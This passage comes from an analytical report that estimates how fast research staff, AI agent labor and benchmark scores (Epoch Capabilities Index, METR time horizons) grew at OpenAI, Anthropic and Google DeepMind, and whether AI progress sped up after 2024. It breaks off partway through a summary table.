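This assumes that Anthropic calculated revenue per employee the same way in both years. The result is about 15% below the market-research estimate, so that method worked much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The result is harder to reconcile with the 3,000 employees that Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reported in December 2025, since the company would have had to grow by half in about two months. The press figure may be rounded up or include people who aren't employees.

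### Growth before and after ChatGPT

The table lists the more reliable figures. OpenAI's figure for September 2025 is half the market-research estimate, and Anthropic's is the one calculated above.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | | up to 15 | |
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | |
| November 2024 | | 950 | |
| September 2025 | about 3,700 | about 1,950 | about 6,700 |
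| Early 2026 | about 4,500 | | |
| September 2026 | | about 5,300 | |
| End of 2026 | 8,000 planned | | |

The table has no figure for OpenAI before 2023, but the company started at the end of 2015, which limits how fast it can have grown. Reaching 375 people by February 2023 took growth of 1.7x a year if it started with 10 people, or 1.3x if it started with 50. From February 2023 to early 2026, its staff grew 2.2x a year.

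OpenAI's headcount grew faster after ChatGPT, by about 1.2 doublings a year compared with 0.4 to 0.7 before. The difference may be slightly larger, because the count of 375 includes anyone hired in the three months after ChatGPT's release. Growth was fastest in 2023, at about 2.6x a year, and then averaged about 2.1x a year until early 2026. The company's plan for 2026 amounts to 1.8x.

Anthropic's history before 2023 is too short to show whether its staff grew faster afterward. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him. If all 15 were at Anthropic in early 2021, its staff grew 2.4x a year until the start of 2023, then 3.0x a year until September 2026. If only half of them had joined by early 2021, the earlier rate was about 3.4x a year, so growth slowed.

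Anthropic's staff grew 3.5x during 2023 and about 3.2x in the year to November 2024. Amodei said the company then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain the quality of its recruits, and growth fell to about 2.3x a year until September 2025. It rose to 2.7x over the following year.

DeepMind's 1.4x comes from a single trend fitted to its whole history, so it can't show whether growth changed after 2022.

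### Researchers and everyone else

OpenAI and Anthropic began mainly as research organizations and then built large businesses, so growth in their total staff overstates growth in their research staff. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) looked at the jobs the main developers were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up the largest group of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and research was a small share.

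| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its open roles, which implies a total of about 700. Around 50 of the 700 were in research and nearly 200 in sales.

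If new hires follow the same pattern as the openings and few people leave, the growth in research staff is

research growth factor = 1 + (research share of hires ÷ research share of existing staff) × (growth factor of all staff − 1)

The companies don't publish the research share of their existing staff, so the next table shows results for three assumed shares. It uses OpenAI's planned growth in 2026 (1.8x) and Anthropic's growth in the year to September 2026 (2.7x).

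| Research share of existing staff | Research growth at OpenAI | Research growth at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3x | 2.0x |
| 30% | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 40% | 1.1x | 1.5x |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could nearly double its total staff while increasing its research staff by less than a third. The results are probably too low, however. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, and companies also recruit well-known researchers without advertising. Some engineering jobs, such as building the software that runs large experiments, also contribute directly to new models.

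Anthropic's employment records suggest a smaller difference, although they cover all technical staff. The company's Anthropic Institute published a study of them in October 2026. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of staff over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Applying those shares to the headcounts for September 2025 and September 2026 gives about 1,190 and 2,970 technical employees, growth of 2.5x, compared with 2.7x for the whole company. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company's headcount grew threefold over the year, which would mean technical staff grew 2.8x.

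Technical staff include engineers who work on products, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly than technical staff overall. Juniors also fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, a shift that a simple headcount doesn't reflect because it counts beginners and experienced researchers equally.

The change in staff mix also weakens the evidence that growth in OpenAI's research staff sped up. If researchers made up half of its employees in early 2023 and a quarter in early 2026, research staff grew sixfold (about 1.8x a year) while total staff grew twelvefold (about 2.2x a year). The 1.8x rate is close to the top of the estimated range for OpenAI's growth before 2023. Growth in research staff may still have sped up after ChatGPT, but by less than growth in total staff did.

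Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. Google's sales staff sell DeepMind's models, so DeepMind can have a much higher proportion of researchers than OpenAI. xAI was advertising 27 jobs preparing and labeling training data, which its rivals mostly leave to contractors.

### The leading developers combined

When a researcher moves from one lab to another, the new employer's headcount rises but the number of people working on leading models does not. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Adding up headcounts across developers avoids this problem.

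OpenAI and Anthropic together grew from about 460 employees in early 2023 to 5,650 in September 2025, or 2.6x a year. Including Google DeepMind, which was much larger than either at the start, lowers the rate considerably. If DeepMind's staff grew 1.4x a year throughout, it had about 2,750 people in early 2023, and the three companies' combined staff grew 1.7x a year from then until September 2025. Before ChatGPT, the combined rate would have been about 1.4x a year, since DeepMind made up most of the total.

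Combined headcount growth sped up, but this can happen without any company hiring faster than before. When one company grows 1.4x a year and another 2.5x, the second makes up more of the total each year and pulls the combined rate up. The early total is also uncertain because of the merger with Google Brain. If the estimate of 2,750 leaves out 1,000 people who were at Google Brain in early 2023, the combined growth rate afterward drops from 1.7x to 1.5x a year, nearly the same as the earlier rate.

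### Authors of published papers

Counts of published authors cover many more companies and go back further. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, used OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly papers, to collect 66,175 AI papers from 2010 to June 2023 that had an author at one of the leading companies. They counted the distinct authors at each company in each year, treating identical names at the same company in the same year as one person.

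Cottier and colleagues published each company's average over the whole period because they wanted to compare companies, not measure growth. The yearly counts behind those averages would also be a poor test of a change after 2022, because the data stop about six months after ChatGPT's release and OpenAlex has fewer papers for 2021 and especially 2022. One of OpenAlex's main sources, Microsoft Academic Graph, stopped adding new entries in May 2021, so a drop in the number of authors in those years could come entirely from missing papers.

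The counts for individual companies can also be badly wrong. OpenAlex credited OpenAI with 81 papers, although 236 listed OpenAI in the authors' affiliations. It initially missed the GPT-3 paper but included a 2017 reprint of the 2012 AlexNet paper, because one of the authors had since moved to OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues corrected the data by hand and added 82 papers, which raised OpenAI's average number of authors a year from 16 to 31. Anthropic was too new to be in the data.

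Even a complete catalog of publications would miss researchers whose employers don't let them publish. If a company doubles its research staff from 500 to 1,000 while the share who publish in a given year falls from 60% to 30%, the number of authors stays at 300. Developers have become more secretive about their largest models since 2022, so author counts probably understate recent growth in research staff more than earlier growth.

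More recent data cover only a few companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can show how the mix of openings changes but not how many researchers either company employed before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's count of newly funded AI companies grew faster after 2023 than before 2021, so more employers were probably competing for researchers. But that count doesn't measure how many people the companies employ, and it excludes Google and Meta, which employ many AI researchers. The number of researchers in the industry may have grown faster after 2022, but neither these figures nor the author counts can establish it.

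## Research staff adjusted for skill, pay and AI assistance

Even a complete count of AI researchers would only roughly measure how much research they do, because some researchers contribute far more than others and a headcount leaves out the coding agents they now run. The experience of a workforce can also change as it grows. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that the median age of AI researchers in American industry fell from 39 to 37 over about two decades. Anthropic, by contrast, has recently shifted away from junior hires.

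Quality-adjusted research labor is a staff count that weights each researcher by their estimated contribution. The weights usually come from pay or published work. Both are hard to apply to AI developers, and the main studies that use them cover nothing after mid-2023.

### Why doubling a team may not double its output

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to fit a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

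growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is the level of a technology, such as how efficiently a program uses its computer, *I* is the research input, and θ is a constant. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. λ determines how much an increase in research input speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling it multiplies the rate by only 2^0.75 ≈ 1.7.

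Economists call the second case "stepping on toes" because researchers duplicate one another's work. They have not agreed on the value of λ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) expect less duplication when a field grows gradually than when it doubles in a year, and AI developers have often more than doubled their staff in a year.

However, a constant λ doesn't affect whether growth sped up. The combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grew roughly 1.4x a year before ChatGPT and 1.7x a year afterward. With λ at 0.75, those rates become about 1.3x and 1.5x, but the number of doublings a year still rises by the same proportion as without the adjustment.

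Computing power also limits what extra researchers can add. In an example from Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), a developer can run only ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good one learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little if they would all learn from the same two experiments. Erdil and colleagues warn that studies of software progress may miss the contribution of growing compute for experiments if they count only researchers.

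### Dividing research spending by a wage

Bloom and colleagues estimate research input from money:

effective researchers = research spending ÷ skilled wage

The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A company that spends $500 million on research when that average is $100,000 has 5,000 effective researchers. If the company has already hired the best people and adds weaker ones at lower pay, each new hire counts for less than an existing researcher.

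By this measure, the number of effective researchers at more than 30 semiconductor companies and equipment makers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The added research effort only kept progress at the same pace.

The method is less suited to AI developers because so much of their research budget goes to computers. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies economic policy, points out that the number of effective researchers is not a headcount, since research budgets also cover equipment and materials. At $1 million a researcher, which Epoch AI treats as ordinary pay at the leading developers, OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute alone would count as about 5,000 effective researchers in 2024 and 9,000 in 2025. OpenAI probably had fewer than 4,000 employees in total in the autumn of 2025. Measuring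 people separately from chips would require figures for research staff pay alone, which developers don't publish.

Even that figure is ambiguous when pay jumps suddenly. The next table compares two possible second years for a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, with the wider graduate wage staying at $100,000.

| Case | Researchers | Average pay | Total pay | Divided by the researchers' own pay | Divided by the graduate wage |
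|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 million | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Year 2, rivals bid up the pay of the same people | 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Year 2, the lab replaces them with people who each do twice as much | 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The lab does twice as much research only in the last row, but the middle and last rows have the same second-year figures. Dividing by the researchers' own pay misses the improvement in the last row, while dividing by the graduate wage shows an improvement in the middle row that did not happen.

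The same problem affects real data from before ChatGPT. Akcigit and colleagues matched people who had published papers to confidential US employment records and identified 42,000 AI researchers. About 7,500 worked in industry in 2001–2010 and about 18,000 in 2011–2021, a 2.4x increase. Their average pay rose about 1.3x after inflation, so their total pay rose about 3.1x. Dividing total pay by AI researchers' own average pay gives 2.4x growth in research labor, while dividing it by a wage that only kept up with inflation gives 3.1x. The right figure depends on whether the later researchers were paid more because they were more productive or only because they were scarcer.

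Either way, growth was only about 1.1x a year, compared with an estimated 1.4x for the leading developers. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a common problem in young fields, where a narrow measure of research input often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Growth can therefore seem to speed up when the count switches from AI researchers in industry to staff at the companies that now lead.

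The largest pay rises went to the best-paid researchers. Akcigit and colleagues found that pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Industry pay began to climb steeply in the early 2010s, when large companies were building deep-learning teams. The data end a year before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether pay rose faster after that, but they show that companies were already competing hard for top researchers.

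### Weighting researchers by citations

Weighting people by their past work avoids the problem of pay:

quality-adjusted staff = sum over all researchers of (a researcher's citations a year ÷ the average researcher's citations a year)

Suppose that 10 of a lab's 100 researchers receive four times the average number of citations and the other 90 receive the average. Its quality-adjusted staff is 10 × 4 + 90 × 1 = 130. The lab then hires 100 people who receive half the average, which raises the total by 50 to 180. Headcount has doubled, but the adjusted count has grown only about 1.4x.

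Citations are a poor measure of new hires' skill, because papers take years to collect them and a promising graduate may have none. Researchers also publish less after joining a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving to industry, academics published almost two-thirds fewer papers than similar academics who had moved to another university. A measure based on recent citations would therefore understate the skill of researchers who join the companies that build the leading models.

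Cottier and colleagues found that authors at OpenAI received an average of 96 citations a year, compared with 47 at DeepMind and 26 at Microsoft. If an analyst used these company averages as weights, 100 people moving from Microsoft to DeepMind would raise the quality-adjusted total by the equivalent of about 80 Microsoft researchers, even though their skills had not changed. The weights therefore have to be assigned to each person rather than to their employer.

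The weight given to each author also depends on the citation database. Cottier and colleagues counted citations in OpenAlex and compared some of the counts with those in Semantic Scholar, another database of papers. Semantic Scholar listed about 4.2 times as many citations for OpenAI's papers, but only twice as many for Microsoft's. Switching databases would raise the weight of an OpenAI author relative to a Microsoft author from about 3.7 to almost 8. That difference is larger than any plausible change in the skill of OpenAI's staff over a few years.

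### How concentrated influential research is

A few companies produce a large share of the influential work. The table shows the number of papers from 2010 to June 2023 in Cottier and colleagues' data and the average citations per paper in its publication year and the next three years.

| Company | Papers | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
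| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |

Most companies publish very little. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) reports that Google's researchers wrote nearly one in seven industry AI papers, while about half of the 160 smaller companies in the data had published at most two each.

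Cottier and colleagues also studied who invented the techniques behind large language models. They took a list of techniques from a survey of the field, found the paper that introduced each one, and checked which of the ten largest documented models used it. Developers most often adopted techniques from Google (again without DeepMind), including the transformer. They adopted OpenAI's about a third as often, and Meta's and DeepMind's came next. Google, OpenAI and Meta introduced most of the techniques on the list.

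None of this evidence shows whether research became more concentrated after 2022. Google and Microsoft had the most citations in both 2010 to 2016 and 2017 to 2023, but the data stop too early to show a change after ChatGPT, and developers' growing secrecy would distort a later count. The figures also cover whole companies, so they don't show what share of Google's or OpenAI's influence came from a few individuals.

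### What the 2025 bidding for researchers shows

In 2025, Meta reportedly offered packages worth $100 million to attract top researchers from OpenAI. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* compares such deals to contracts in professional sports, such as quarterback Patrick Mahomes's ten-year, $450 million contract. Epoch AI estimates that the most sought-after AI researchers earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues and over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher.

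Pay differences this large don't require equally large differences in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, which appears when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people can't replace that person. A better training method can reach all of ChatGPT's users at once, so a company may pay far more for someone only slightly better than the next candidate. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams.

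Weighting researchers by pay instead of ability can considerably change a lab's quality-adjusted headcount. Suppose 10 of a lab's 1,000 researchers earn $30 million each and the rest earn $1 million each. Weighted by pay, the 10 count as 300 people, and the lab has 1,290 quality-adjusted researchers. In Epoch AI's example of the ten experiments, the exceptional researcher learns 1.5 times as much as the very good one. With that weight, the lab has only 1,005. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality, so neither total is reliable.

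The bidding is therefore good evidence that companies thought a few people mattered a lot, but weak evidence that research effort increased. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta does not change the total number of researchers worldwide. The researcher may get more done at a company with more spare chips, but the extra chips account for that gain.

Researchers who move from universities to companies raise the total only if it covers industry alone. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of American AI researchers who work in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, so the growth factor for industry researchers was about 1.4 times that for all researchers. A count limited to companies would include this shift as new research labor, although the people were already doing research or would have done it elsewhere.

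### AI agents as research labor

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software with limited supervision. They do work that used to take researchers' time, but headcounts don't include them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, almost 98% of OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex, compared with about 40% in August 2025. The figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

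OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values researchers' use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. According to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart, the median stayed near zero through February, reached about $50 by April and $150 by June, and then climbed steeply from late July. From April to late August, it doubled every five or six weeks on average. Epoch AI fitted trends with breakpoints to OpenAI's data and found in October that spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

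Growth this fast is possible only from a very small base. Another year of monthly doublings would take the median researcher's spending from $600 to about $2.5 million a day. Spending is also an imperfect measure of work. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If that model costs more to use, some of the increase comes from the higher price.

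OpenAI also reports how long agents run. In mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labor, and before June it had used less than one. One way to add this to the staff count is

research labor = human labor × (1 + agent-workdays per human workday × value of an agent-workday)

where the value is relative to a day of a researcher's own work. If an agent-workday is worth as much as a human one, research labor is 4.1 times human labor alone. If it is worth a tenth as much, research labor is only 1.3 times as large.

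Dividing the value of agent use by a researcher's wage gives another estimate. A researcher who earns $1 million a year over about 250 workdays earns $4,000 a day, so $600 of agent use equals the pay for 0.15 researcher-days, and $7,000 equals 1.75. Mean use is probably well above the median because a few people use agents far more than the rest, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than the gap between 0.15 and 3.1. At Anthropic, the value of staff's own use of Claude exceeded monthly employee costs, according to Rai's account of the company's filings.

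Several limits make an agent's time less valuable than a researcher's. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects that the main bottlenecks will become compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown considerably.

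In its study of the engineers who build Codex, Epoch AI points out that estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI are only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI they would have built less or something different. Adding agents' labor to a staff count also risks counting one input twice, because the chips they run on are already included in the developer's compute spending.

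Anthropic measures AI assistance differently, by the share of work that AI leads. It reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as rated by its own models. It has found no sustained period in which AI made the company's progress twice as fast, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of the work without supervision and gave no help with the rest, people would have 74% left to do, so the same staff could progress 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace in this way would require Claude to do half of the work. In practice, Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, which adds to the gain, and people supervise the tasks it leads, which reduces it.

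Benchmarks can't easily show how much the agents add. METR (2026) notes that attributing faster progress to AI's own research also requires estimates of what human researchers and training compute contributed. Any effect also becomes visible only after a developer has built the improvement into a model. In October 2026, Epoch AI still answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

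Agent labor, whatever its size in 2026, came too late to explain a break in 2024, though it may have helped to sustain the faster pace since then. In August 2025, a year after the latest date in Epoch AI's interval for the break, only about 40% of OpenAI's staff used Codex, and at the start of 2026 the median researcher still used agents only modestly. Epoch AI suggests, as one possible explanation for AI companies' recent revenue growth, that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, more than a year and a half after the most likely date of the break.

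## How much, and when, benchmark progress sped up

Most of the evidence that AI has improved faster since 2024 comes from two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The table gives both measures for some leading models, using the data used in Epoch AI's first study of the change.

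| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 289 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were released 13 months apart. Over the next eight months, the ECI rose 15 points and the time horizon grew sixfold. The two measures can diverge, as with Claude Opus 4.5, which has the same ECI as GPT-5 but twice its time horizon. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

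### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and kept the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterward, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3x to 3.1x). Steady progress on this index adds a constant number of points a year, so the comparison is between slopes, not growth factors.

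The evidence for a bend is moderate. The bent line has a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4 for a single line (lower is better), and it had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resamples. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve in this study.

Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would then double every five. October is two months after the end of the 90% interval for the ECI break, but the two dates could reflect one event. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. A sudden jump that month would pull the fitted bend to an earlier date, because the two fitted lines have to meet.

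### The slow year after GPT-4

The size of the speed-up depends on the oldest and least reliable scores. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break, and four of those came out before 2023, when few models had been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI had to include older models with as few as three benchmark scores. It scores DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, at 104, with an interval from 82 to 110.

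Epoch AI warns readers about these scores but says that its conclusions barely change without them. Refitting the two lines to the 13 record-setting models from GPT-4 on still gives a bend in early 2024 and a climb of about 16 points a year after it. But the fitted slope before the bend drops from 8 points a year to almost nothing, so "nearly twice as fast" no longer describes the change.

With the early scores included, the record rose about 17 points a year from Gopher to GPT-4, slightly faster than it has since April 2024. If those scores are roughly right, progress was fast until GPT-4, slow for a year, and then fast again, and the 8 points a year is an average of a fast stretch and a slow one. The intervals are too wide to rely on this reading, but it is a reason to treat the speed-up as a change from the pace of 2023, which may have been unusually slow, and not necessarily from the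 pace before it.

### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, using the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and two indexes of its own. One index combined several sets of math problems, from competition questions to the research-level FrontierMath. The other was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

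Epoch AI fitted eight trends to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another was a line with one break, and a third used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were curves that get steeper over time, ranging from one that bends very gently to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

To compare them, Epoch AI fitted each trend to the data up to a certain date, predicted the next six months of scores, and measured the error. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. This test favors a flexible curve only if it predicts new data well, since such a curve can always fit old data closely. Epoch AI did this with four versions of each dataset, because companies now release models more often and more releases can look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held in all four.

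Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across those three. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. For any single measure, though, several steepening curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. This matters for forecasts because two straight lines and a hyperbola give similar values for 2025 but very different ones for 2028.

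WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

### Reasoning models since September 2024

Epoch AI later fitted the two lines directly to the ECI, using scores as of 1 September 2026 and excluding models from before 2023. The record among reasoning models rose 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Among other models, it rose 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). The gap between the lines in September 2024 was nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

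The ratio of 14 to 6 is larger than in the first study partly because this fit leaves out the fast rise of 2022. The slower line, for non-reasoning models, also ends early because Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Nobody knows how fast non-reasoning models would have improved if developers had kept building them.

Growth in the record score did not speed up again in the first half of 2026. The record rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June, or 15 points a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, scored slightly below Fable 5.

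### Whether the units create the speed-up

Index points have no natural meaning, so the scale itself might produce the bend. For its math index, Epoch AI assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, raising ability from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. The steps in ability are equal, but the gains in the score shrink. Someone who assumed a different formula would space the same models differently, and what looks like steady progress on one scale could look like faster or slower progress on another.

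But a change of scale can't explain everything. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio of the two slopes unchanged. A smooth curved scale stretches the trend by the same factor just before and just after any given date, so it can't create or remove a sharp bend, though it could remove a gradual one. The objection therefore has some merit, because the data do not clearly distinguish a sharp bend in 2024 from a trend that steepened gradually.

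METR's unit, human working time, is easier to interpret, but its growth can still be measured in either minutes or doublings. In minutes, the time horizon has grown by more each year since the series began. It shows a distinct speed-up in 2024 only in doublings.

### Whether the measures confirm each other

The ECI, the time horizon and the math index track the same few companies' models, so they are not independent evidence. Epoch AI points out that they also draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have focused their training on them. All three measures would rise together if models improved on checkable tasks but little else. They are therefore good evidence that something changed in 2024, but weaker evidence that AI improved faster at everything.

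METR has started to test work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations of public models on 20 November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Because these tasks are new, they measure performance in 2026 but provide no trend from before 2024.

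In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in a messy workplace, using data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to forecast ordinary work. It has less bearing on 2024, because a few months of data from 2026 can't show whether progress on real work sped up two years earlier.

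### A second speed-up at Anthropic

Publicly reported benchmark progress continued at a steady pace in early 2026, but one company's internal models may have improved faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the source of the training compute finding that Globaia described. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined results for unreleased Anthropic models.

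METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The baseline starts at almost the same time as the ECI's break, so this would be a second speed-up on top of the first. The estimates vary with the method:

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, plausibly 1.3x to 3x |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
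| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |

The first and last rows come from *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), a Spanish-language press report. The second comes from *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express), and the other two come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

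Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose about 16 points a year until Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, or 1.3 times as fast. Claude Fable 5 came out twelve days later and scored almost 5 points higher. Including it raises the later rate to 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier one, so this one release accounts for most of the speed-up in the public scores.

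thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. His reply is that the unreleased models rule this out, because they continue the faster climb. They also explain why METR's 1.9x is higher than Anthropic's 1.7x. Outsiders can't examine those models, so the strongest evidence for a lasting change is also the hardest to check.

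Anthropic may also have been catching up. In September 2025 its best public model was about 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 it held the record. A company improves faster than the field while it closes a gap, even if the field's pace stays the same. That would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4x when it included other developers' models.

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up but was otherwise unsure what had caused it. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. According to Infobae, METR thought the 2x figure might be too high because the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal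 model made them about 12 times as productive.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster.

The choice of baseline also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted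 version. Anthropic said in its prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR measured its 2x figure against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the ratio would be smaller against the fastest sustained stretch within or before that period.

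## Whether the inputs sped up enough to explain the benchmarks

Several inputs to AI began to grow faster after ChatGPT's release, though at different times. The largest training runs kept growing at roughly the same rate as before. The table collects the growth factors from the earlier sections. Its first column of figures covers growth up to 2022, or as close to 2022 as the data allow.

| Input | Growth a year up to 2022 | In 2023 | Since 2024 | When growth changed | Confidence |
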